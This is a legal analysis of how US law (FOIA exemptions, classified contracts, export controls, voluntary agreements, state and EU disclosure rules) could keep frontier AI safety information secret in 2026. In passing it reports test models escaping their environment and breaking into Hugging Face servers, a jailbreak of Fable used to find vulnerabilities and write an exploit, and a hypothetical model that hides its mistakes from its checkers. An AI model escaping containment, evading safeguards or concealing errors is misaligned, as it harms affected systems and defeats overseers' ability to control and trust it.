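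Business groups want Congress to add a ten-year renewal of the Act to the annual defense bill, Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. The House included one in its version of the bill. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). As of November 23, the Act was due to expire on December 11.

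If the Act lapses, information that companies shared while it was in force stays protected, because the expiry clause keeps the Act in effect for that information. A company that reports a flaw after the lapse would need another protection, such as PCII or Exemption 4. A company lawyer should therefore check the date of each submission before promising that it is exempt.

### Exemption 4 after *Argus Leader*

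Exemption 4 can cover a company's confidential information even if the information is unrelated to security. In 2011 the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Agriculture Department how much money each store received from food stamps. Under the test most courts used at the time, to withhold the information the government usually had to show that release would probably cause the companies substantial competitive harm. The newspaper won in the lower courts because the stores' likely losses looked too small.

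The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary. Three justices would still have required that disclosure cause genuine harm.

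A frontier developer can easily meet the new legal test for much of what it tells officials, because it keeps its unreleased evaluation results and customer lists private and an agency can promise confidentiality in a sentence. It could not meet the test for results it had already published in a system card.

A 2016 amendment to FOIA partly restores a harm requirement. An agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. The newspaper's request was too old for this rule to apply. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York held that the relevant harm under Exemption 4 is harm to the commercial or financial interests of the company that submitted the information. Embarrassment alone would probably not be enough. A developer that wanted to hide a report of its model's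 misbehavior would have a better argument if competitors could learn something valuable from the report.

Officials have little freedom to release this material. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, and agencies normally warn a company before releasing its records so that it can object.

### The secret framework and GOLD EAGLE

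Executive Order 14409 classified the process for measuring models' hacking abilities but did not mention classifying the voluntary framework for reviewing models before release.

The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. According to Protect Democracy's brief, an unnamed official defended keeping it private on August 3, saying the White House would not "broadcast" things to the world merely because they were unclassified. The next day, White House staff went over the framework with invited companies. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participants would get the details, and allied governments outside the process would have to guess at them.

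Some of the contents leaked anyway, and the same brief collects press accounts from people who had attended or heard about White House meetings. They described a covered model as a closed-source system with advanced capabilities that could endanger national security, though the framework apparently doesn't clearly define either part of that description. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the model for up to 30 days, during which the developer would hold it in a high-security environment, log all access and restrict its own employees' use. The framework doesn't cover open-source models.

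The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, and the White House launched it as GOLD EAGLE on July 14. AI models can now find flaws faster than people can fix them. The clearinghouse is supposed to stop companies from duplicating each other's searches, confirm which flaws are real and get the most urgent ones patched first. The White House did not name the participating companies or publish the terms of their participation.

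GOLD EAGLE depends on the 2015 Act because companies want legal protection before they tell the government and each other about unpatched flaws. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes a senior official who said at the launch that unless the Act was renewed, "this effort is fundamentally challenged". The complaint adds that the Act protects companies that share information but does not authorize anyone to set up a clearinghouse, so GOLD EAGLE's legal basis is still unclear.

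The project had already shrunk by September. A newsletter from the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes it as using VINCE, an existing platform for coordinating reports of software flaws, instead of the broader system announced in July. Critics doubted that the platform's staff could handle the number of flaws AI would find, and worried that a single store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers. The risk of hacking is a good reason to keep individual reports secret for a time, but not much of a reason to hide the terms on which companies take part.

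### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy asked four agencies on August 7 for the text of the framework, the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the participants and the legal authority for both programs. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks and thresholds. It wanted the records before Congress voted on the 2015 Act. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) replied that it had too few staff to answer within the usual 20 working days. Protect Democracy sued on September 1.

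The White House science office soon produced 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions. On September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records.

When ONCD refused on October 30 to release any of the records, it supplied a *Vaughn* index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's account of the index gives these details:

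| Records | Pages | Date (2026) | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs naming trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Officials began approving trusted partners about five weeks before the framework was final. The draft order is the only record that the government linked to its legal authority, and it predates both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The index lists no terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE, although Protect Democracy had asked for them. Written terms may not exist, or the search may have missed them.

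The administration has given only brief reasons. ONCD predicted damage to national security, cited the labs' confidential customer lists, and claimed protection for legal advice, internal deliberations and communications with the President.

The security case for hiding the companies' names is reasonable. If a foreign intelligence service knew which companies had early access to a powerful hacking model, it would know where to try to steal the model, and some of those companies might have weaker security than the lab. Labs might also stop giving the government their customer lists if officials published them. Neither reason explains why the public cannot see the review procedure.

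### How a judge would test the claims

A judge in a FOIA case decides afresh whether an exemption applies, and the agency has to prove that it does. A federal court in Colorado described the usual approach as reading FOIA broadly and its exemptions narrowly. The government can answer that the Supreme Court warned judges in *Argus Leader* not to add limits that Congress did not write.

The government normally submits sworn statements explaining the harm it expects. The judge can also read the records in private, which would not take long because there are only 60 pages.

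Courts usually defer to officials' predictions of harm under Exemption 1, but officials must still be specific. FOIA Advisor, a website that follows these cases, summarizes a ruling that the Commerce Department lawfully withheld records about which foreign companies to put on an export blacklist. The department had explained that release would reveal intelligence targets and enforcement priorities. ONCD would need to give a similar explanation for the framework.

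The timing of the classification is a further problem. If the framework was unclassified on August 3, as the official's remark implies, someone must have classified it later. Once an agency receives a FOIA request for records, Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify them only one document at a time, and only with the personal participation, or under the direction, of the agency's head, deputy head or a designated senior official. A judge could ask who classified the framework and when. If the government replied that the official misspoke, it would have to explain how staff shared a classified document with companies, since only people with clearances may see one.

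Under Exemption 3, a judge decides whether the statute qualifies and then whether it covers the record. The 2015 Act has a good chance of qualifying, although it is not on the Department of Justice's list of statutes that courts have accepted. It requires withholding and specifically cites Exemption 3, as statutes passed since 2009 must.

The second question is much harder for the government. A list of trusted partners names customers that may use a model, but does not describe a flaw, an attack or a way of stopping one. Government lawyers could argue that early access helps the partners defend themselves, so selecting them is a defensive measure. But the Act defines a defensive measure as something applied to an information system or the information on it, and a list of approved customers is not applied to anything. If the list counted as an "attribute of a cybersecurity threat", the phrase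 could cover almost any document about computer security.

The Act's FOIA provision is also a poor fit because it protects what companies share with the government, and the government sent these messages to the labs. Officials can argue that the names came from the labs' own lists, but the Act would protect those lists only if they too were indicators or defensive measures. The provision fits the framework even less well, because officials wrote it. The Act could still protect any passages that repeat attack methods a company had reported.

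A win on this point could let the government withhold more than the protected passages themselves. In the Commerce Department case, the judge took the view that an agency need not separate out the harmless parts of a record that Exemption 3 covers. If the judge in Protect Democracy's case agreed, one protected passage might be enough to keep the whole framework secret. Other judges may not accept that reading of FOIA.

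Exemption 4 seems to fit the names better, since companies often keep customer lists private, but it covers only information an agency obtained from someone outside the government. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2010), the Federal Reserve tried to withhold the names of banks that had received emergency loans. The appeals court in New York ordered it to release the names because the loans were the Federal Reserve's own decisions, even though the banks had supplied the information in their applications. A government decision to approve a trusted partner looks similar. But the ruling does not bind a court in Washington, and the government could distinguish it by showing that it approved the labs' lists without changing them.

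Exemption 5 probably protects most of the draft order, which includes discussions with Justice Department lawyers about legal authority. It is a weaker basis for withholding the framework. The deliberative process privilege covers advice given before a decision, and courts have long refused to let agencies use it to hide the rules they apply. The presidential communications privilege can cover final documents, but a Washington judge rejected it in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013) for an unclassified presidential directive that officials had circulated widely within the government. The White House went further with the framework by showing it to companies.

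On this evidence, Protect Democracy is more likely to get at least part of the framework than to get the draft order. The names might be released or withheld. A war would strengthen the government's claim under Exemption 1, but a customer list still would not qualify as a cyber threat indicator.

Congress could make these arguments less important by requiring review. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace voluntary access with mandatory NSA review, backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker. PCII covers only voluntary submissions to DHS, so it would be a poor fit for that program. Congress would have to decide in the bill how much of what the NSA learned the public could see.

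### What the company can still publish

None of these exemptions prevents a company from disclosing the information itself. The developer that told DHS about the power grid can publish the same report the next day, even if DHS has marked its copy as PCII. A lab that shares a flaw under the 2015 Act can describe it at a conference. Labs that received the White House framework can publish it unless an agreement or a valid classification prohibits it.

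An incident at OpenAI showed the difference between the two kinds of secrecy. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident and why its safeguards had failed. The same day, two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 records of what the AI agents did. Protect Democracy points out in its complaint that these researchers could not find out whether the government's secret framework tests for the same kind of failure.

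The exemptions give companies some reason to stay quiet. A developer that publishes its report can no longer call the contents confidential under Exemption 4, so its lawyers may advise against publishing. Executive Order 14409 also allows "nondisclosure requirements" when a developer gives the government early access to a model. The public does not know whether those requirements restrict only officials or the developer as well. Any restrictions on the developer would be ones it agreed to.

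## Secrecy through contracts, export controls and voluntary agreement

The government often doesn't need a new law to keep an AI company quiet. It can hire the company and attach secrecy requirements to the work, require a license before foreigners may use a model, or ask the company not to disclose information. Of these, only export controls can be imposed without the company's consent, and they mostly restrict who can get a model rather than what its developer may say about it.

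### How a classified contract works

Officials can classify information "produced by or for" the government, so hiring a company to do research lets them classify the results. Before the company can see anything secret, it needs a facility clearance, an official finding that it can protect secrets up to a given level. An agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor the company. The company then discloses its foreign owners and lenders, gets its senior managers cleared, appoints a security officer and signs a security agreement. If foreign investors have too much influence, the government can require the company to keep them away from the work.

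The contract refers the company to a security classification guide, in which officials list which facts about a project are classified, at what level and for how long. A guide for a military AI system might list the Army's use of the model as unclassified but the model's error rate at identifying vehicles as Secret. An engineer who writes a report looks up each fact and marks the page accordingly.

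Cleared contractors need the agency's approval to publish even unclassified information about a classified contract. A standard Defense Department clause requires similar approval for unclassified information about the contract or "any program related to this contract", except for information that is already public and some basic research. A developer that accepts this clause may need permission to publish material that could not be classified.

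### Secrecy agreements that last for life

Anyone who gets access to classified information, including company employees, personally signs a nondisclosure agreement that lasts for life unless the government releases them in writing.

In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court strictly enforced such a promise. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had agreed to let the agency review anything he wrote about it, but in 1977 he published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. Although the government did not claim, for purposes of the case, that the book contained classified information, the Court ruled against him 6–3 without hearing oral argument. It ordered him to hand over his profits and submit future writing about the agency for review. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in dissent that the majority was enforcing "a species of prior restraint".

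A lawyer for an AI company should check which secrecy agreement each employee signed. The standard form forbids disclosing classified information and requires signers to ask first if they are unsure whether something is classified, but it does not require them to submit all future writing for review. The agreements for intelligence sources and methods do require review before publication, as Snepp's did. An engineer who signed one of those to help an intelligence agency test a model could need approval for a related blog post twenty years later.

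### How one project can restrict civilian research

Suppose a developer adapts its civilian model to help the Navy track submarines, and the Navy's classification guide lists weaknesses in the system as Secret. The 12 engineers on the project find that a certain kind of input makes the model report high confidence in wrong answers. The flaw comes from the civilian model, so the public version has it too.

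A month later, the company's civilian safety team finds the same flaw. Nobody on that team has worked for the Navy, and the company paid for their research, so they can publish it. But the 12 engineers cannot confirm the flaw or tell them how serious it is. If one of the engineers had moved to the civilian team or commented on the draft, the company might be unable to prove that the finding was independent. A cautious lawyer would then send the draft to the Navy and wait for a reply.

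A developer can reduce this problem by separating the teams and keeping dated records of civilian findings. It can also ask for a guide that covers the Navy's version and data but not the underlying model. Such a guide is much easier to negotiate before signing than after somebody finds a flaw.

Contract terms can also reach companies that never deal with the government. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, describes an Energy Department clause on "unbiased" AI that applies to subcontractors at every level. Even without such a clause, a contractor may demand the same terms from the company that supplies its model. Tillipman discusses procurement conditions in general, but a secrecy clause could spread the same way.

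A company can in principle refuse a contract term. Anthropic wanted limits on military use of its models, and after contract talks broke down, the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, according to Fortune (2026). By late June a court had temporarily blocked both that designation and a government-wide order to stop using Anthropic's technology, as Tillipman notes. The dispute was not about secrecy, but other developers saw how the government might respond if they refused a contract term.

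### What export controls cover

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for exports of goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Emailing a controlled design abroad counts as an export. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

Sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, under the deemed export rule. Even a conversation or a look at a screen can count as sharing. Permanent residents and people with asylum are exempt, but many AI researchers have only temporary visas. If the Commerce Department controlled a training method, a French engineer in San Francisco might need a license to read a colleague's notes on it.

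Export controls do much less to restrict publication. The regulations generally exclude technology and software that are available to the public without restrictions on further sharing, such as a paper posted online or a talk at an open conference. They also exclude the results of basic research that scientists intend to publish. A developer can therefore remove most of its own unclassified research from the controls by publishing it.

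In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but not published weights. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

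Commerce can impose a license requirement on a single company without first writing a rule, by sending it an "is informed" letter. The department does not publish these letters and has often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

### The letter of June 12, 2026

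Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees.

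Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds several problems with this reasoning:

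- Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Lutnick did not identify what the models were supposedly needed to develop, produce or use.
- Customers used the models over the internet and never received a copy. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, Commerce had said that this kind of remote access is not an export.
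- Congress was considering a bill to let Commerce control remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power.
- The military intelligence rule names particular countries, but Lutnick's requirement covered every foreigner in the world.

The law firm adds that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for its worry. Four members of Congress, two from each party, also questioned the procedure. Their letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked whether Commerce had skipped the interagency review and public notice that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the department's letters imposing such controls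 did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On June 26 he let listed American organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. On June 30 he removed the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day.

### What the public learned

Commerce did not publish the letter, but reporters obtained copies. Lutnick warned that the models could reach foreign military intelligence, according to a Reuters story in iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He gave no facts to support the warning, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

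Most of the technical details came from Anthropic, because nothing in the letter stopped the company from talking. That evening, it said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws.

Anthropic gave a fuller account on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku model and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight succeeded. Anthropic also trained a new safeguard that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time.

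This evidence suggests that the jailbreak itself added little danger, but the evidence comes from the company that wanted the order lifted. The government has not published its own assessment. Kessler told the committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", and named CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses models. CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings by then.

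The letter therefore restricted access to the model, not disclosure about it. It could still have hurt safety research if it had lasted longer. The British government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, and under the letter it would have needed an American license to test them again. Anthropic's own foreign researchers would also have needed a license. In a war, a similar order could leave a developer free to describe its model but prevent many of the people best able to check that description from using the model.

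Anthropic also made promises to the government that may outlast the controls. It offered earlier access to important new models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and copies of its reports on misuse before it publishes them. Officials get no stated right to change those reports, but seeing them early gives officials a chance to ask for changes, much as the NSA did with cryptography papers in the 1980s.

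### Is code speech?

The June order controlled access to a model. If Commerce instead tried to stop a developer from publishing code or weights, the developer could cite two encryption cases.

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department treated it as a weapon and told him he needed a license to publish it. He sued, and in 1996 a trial judge held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in 1999, two to one. It found the licensing rules to be a prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no assurance of prompt court review.

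Bernstein's victory does not bind other courts. The full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, but the government let Bernstein post his code before the court ruled, as an essay in Lawfare recounts. Other courts have often cited the withdrawn opinion anyway.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing code but required a license for the same code in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it held that courts must also consider what the code does when someone runs it, and that national security could justify some controls. It sent the case back to the trial court without striking down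 the export rules.

Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because a programmer can learn an idea by reading code but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind AI models but not their weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the free speech objection to California's main AI safety bill of 2024 "quite weak", though its authors disagreed about the bill itself.

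Another essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and have a claim to count as "pure speech". A court that accepted this would apply strict scrutiny, its most demanding test. The argument seems strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights so that scientists can study them, and weakest when a company sends them privately to a customer who only wants to run the model.

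Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the question is unsettled and that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly and go to court to defend a refusal, and the court must rule promptly. Lutnick's letter, which applied "until further notice", included none of these protections.

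### Scientists and newspapers in the Second World War

Asking scientists not to publish avoids most of these legal problems, and it worked surprisingly well in the 1940s. It was less successful in early 1939, when the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries not to publish experiments that might lead to an atomic bomb. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published anyway, and its April paper helped prompt German scientists to alert their government.

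American physicists organized a better system in 1940, after the war had begun. The physicist Gregory Breit suggested that the National Research Council set up a committee to review papers on fission and other sensitive subjects, and it did. Journal editors sent the committee manuscripts, and it advised them which to hold. An author whose paper was held kept credit for the discovery, because the journal recorded when the paper arrived and could print it after the war. Physicists discovered plutonium in early 1941, but the public did not learn of it until 1945.

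This was possible because the field was small, nearly everyone in it feared a German bomb, and a few editors controlled the main journals. Even so, two physicists in California announced the discovery of neptunium in June 1940, to the dismay of British scientists, who saw that it suggested a route to a bomb. The silence itself was also a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

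Newspapers followed a similar arrangement. The Office of Censorship, under the news executive Byron Price, issued a voluntary code for the press in January 1942. It asked editors not to print details such as troop movements, ship locations and war production unless an official had released them. Price could not punish a domestic newspaper for breaking the code. But his requests were specific, editors could call his office for advice at any hour, and competitors faced the same restrictions. The office closed within months of Japan's surrender.

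The press code failed in situations its drafters had not foreseen. In June 1942 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the Navy had known the Japanese plan for the Battle of Midway in advance, which hinted that Americans had broken a Japanese code. The press code did not clearly cover reports about enemy ships in enemy waters. Prosecutors took the case to a grand jury, but the Navy would not explain to the jurors what harm the story had done, and they declined to indict.

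Japan's balloon bombs showed how voluntary secrecy could endanger the public. Japan launched thousands of them to drift across the Pacific, and the Office of Censorship asked the press not to report where they landed. With little news of damage, Japan concluded that the balloons were not working and stopped launching them in April 1945. On May 5, one of the bombs killed a woman and five children who found it on a church picnic in Oregon. Later that month the government decided to warn the public. Officials could probably have warned people what a balloon looked like without telling Japan where any had landed.

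### When AI developers hold back

AI companies have made similar decisions on their own. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. That August two recent graduates released their own copy of the model. OpenAI published the full version in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

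In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, from public release after finding that it could discover serious flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic shared the model with organizations that ran or protected important systems. *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) reports that this program, Project Glasswing, grew from about 20 members to 150. Anthropic still published a system card, so the public could read about the danger without having access to the model.

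At the government's request, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 on June 26, while Anthropic's public model was still offline, to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration approved a wide release on July 8, and describes the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. In October, the Pentagon official Emil Michael also said that export controls could keep labs in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

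A voluntary publication code for AI would be harder to maintain than the physicists' system. Researchers can post a paper without going through an editor, and Chinese labs would not join an American agreement. American companies might also worry that agreeing with competitors to hold back research would violate antitrust law. They have a legal defense under the Defense Production Act if the government formally sponsors the agreement for national defense.

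### Comparing the three routes

| Route | Speed | Reach | Chance of surviving a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified contract | Often months for a first clearance; much faster for a company that has one | The company, its cleared staff and its subcontractors | High for what people learn through the contract; low for independent research |
| Export control letter | Hours | One company's transfers to foreigners, at home or abroad | Fair for unpublished weights and methods; doubtful for remote access; low for a ban on publishing |
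| Voluntary agreement | Days | Only those who agree | High if companies can really refuse; low if officials threatened them |

Contracts are the government's safest route to secrecy because courts usually enforce them, as the Supreme Court did in *Snepp v. United States*. But a contract signed after a war begins would do little to keep secret what the company already knows.

An export control letter is much faster, and it is hard to challenge even when its legal basis is weak. Congress exempted these controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to contest an agency's decision. A challenger must instead argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The controls ended a week later, so the court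 may never rule on whether they were lawful.

A court reviewing a voluntary agreement would look for coercion. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not use threats against them to suppress someone's speech. Kessler's and Michael's remarks were about controlling models, not silencing research. If an official made a similar threat to stop a developer from publishing a safety finding, the developer would have a strong case, but it would have to be willing to sue an important customer that could restrict its next model within hours.

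## What happens to safety frameworks and model reports

California and the European Union require AI developers to publish some of their safety work, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. In a war, a federal secrecy order could forbid what these laws require. Under California's law, federal secrecy takes precedence, so a developer there would rarely face conflicting requirements. It could easily face them in Europe, where regulators can ask for technical details that California doesn't.

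### California's SB 53

California's law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which also have annual revenue above $500 million.

California's *SB 53* requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must address catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. It must also cover models used only internally and the security of unreleased weights. A developer that makes an important change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

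Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report contains little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state whether outside evaluators took part, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. A system card can meet these requirements.

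The law lets a developer make redactions that are "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or "the national security of the United States". The developer may also redact "to comply with any federal or state law". It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

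A large developer that breaks these rules or its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. The fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit may matter more.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act on March 27, 2026. According to Davis Polk (2026), large frontier developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework, and developers must also file disclosures and report incidents. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

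The March amendments brought New York's law much closer to California's, and its redaction rules appear to follow California's too. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 had different grounds for redaction. It allowed companies to protect public safety, trade secrets and privacy, and to withhold information that state or federal law controls, but it did not mention national security by name. A lawyer using an old summary of the bill could therefore cite the wrong ground.

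New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The department's rules could change what a developer must say about a redaction, which is one reason to watch them before a crisis.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the European Union, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and it imposes extra duties on the developers of such models.

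The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish little beyond a summary of the content they used for training. They must give more revealing information to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, when it asks. This includes the model's architecture and size, the training methods, the main design choices and the computing power used. For models with systemic risk, it also includes test results.

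The code of practice, published by the Commission in July 2025, gives developers a recognized way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a company gives the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each covered model. The company also publishes summaries of both where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, but it may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

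The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". But neither its duty to publish a training summary nor the code of practice's rule on public summaries has a general national security exception like California's. The Act also requires regulators to keep the information they receive confidential, partly to protect "public and national security interests".

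The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

### What a developer can cut without a federal order

Suppose a large developer is about to release a model during a war. Nobody in the government has ordered it to keep anything secret. Its draft system card reports that the model:

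- took control of a particular brand of water-plant controller
- can carry out serious cyberattacks without expert help
- sometimes hides its mistakes from the people checking its work

The draft also describes how the company guards the model's weights.

In California, the developer can redact the controller's brand to protect public safety or national security. To protect its own cybersecurity, it can also redact most details of how it guards the weights. The general finding about cyberattacks would be harder to redact, because the law requires a summary of the results and redactions must be "necessary". The developer might meet that standard for a capability nobody else knows about, but probably not if several companies have already announced models with similar abilities.

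The developer may not have to publish the finding about hidden mistakes at all. California requires summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, which cover the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. If the developer tested for hidden mistakes as part of that assessment, it must summarize the results, and none of the grounds for redaction clearly applies. If it found the problem while testing the model's general quality, it can leave the finding out without redacting anything.

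This gap could matter more in a war than the redaction clause. The best system cards contain far more than California requires, including many findings about how models misbehave. A cautious company could cut its reports down to the legal minimum, and readers would see no redactions indicating that something was missing.

The law also leaves out some military risks, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A developer therefore has to assess what criminals might do with its model, but not the risks of the Navy's lawful use of it.

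A model built only for the Pentagon would probably still need a public report, because California's law counts giving a third party access to use a model as deployment, unless the access is mainly for evaluation. A model that a developer uses only internally needs no public report, but the developer must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks of that use, normally every three months.

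### When a federal order forbids publication

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails over state law when the two conflict. If a developer cannot obey both, it must obey the federal law, and a state cannot punish it for doing so.

The developer needs a federal law to rely on, however. A secrecy order on an invention qualifies because Congress authorized it, but a phone call from the White House does not. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the President could not use a memorandum alone to make Texas courts follow an international court's ruling. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 has the same limit. It directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but an agency still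 has to win the case.

The government's best precedent is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), which also concerned a California disclosure law. That law required insurers to reveal details of policies they sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. The Supreme Court struck it down, 5–4, because it interfered with agreements the President had made with other countries. Government lawyers could argue that publishing an AI model's weaknesses interferes with a war even more directly. But the Court relied on formal agreements and a long history of presidents settling such claims, and a wartime request to an AI company would have neither behind it.

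California's SB 53 lets developers make redactions to comply with federal law, and it does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. The contract exception could be the easiest to abuse, because developers choose which contracts to sign. A company that wanted to hide an embarrassing finding could accept broad secrecy terms from the Pentagon and then say that its contract prevents publication. But if the contract allows publication with the Pentagon's approval, there is no strict conflict until the company has asked and the Pentagon has refused.

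How much a report would lose depends on the federal tool:

- A secrecy order on a training method would remove very little, because California doesn't require developers to publish their methods.
- A classified contract could remove test results that the company produced for the government. The company would still have to summarize the results of its own tests.
- An export control letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 would not excuse the developer from publishing a report on a model it had already released.
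- A new law that made nearly all information about frontier models secret could reduce the results to a blank page.

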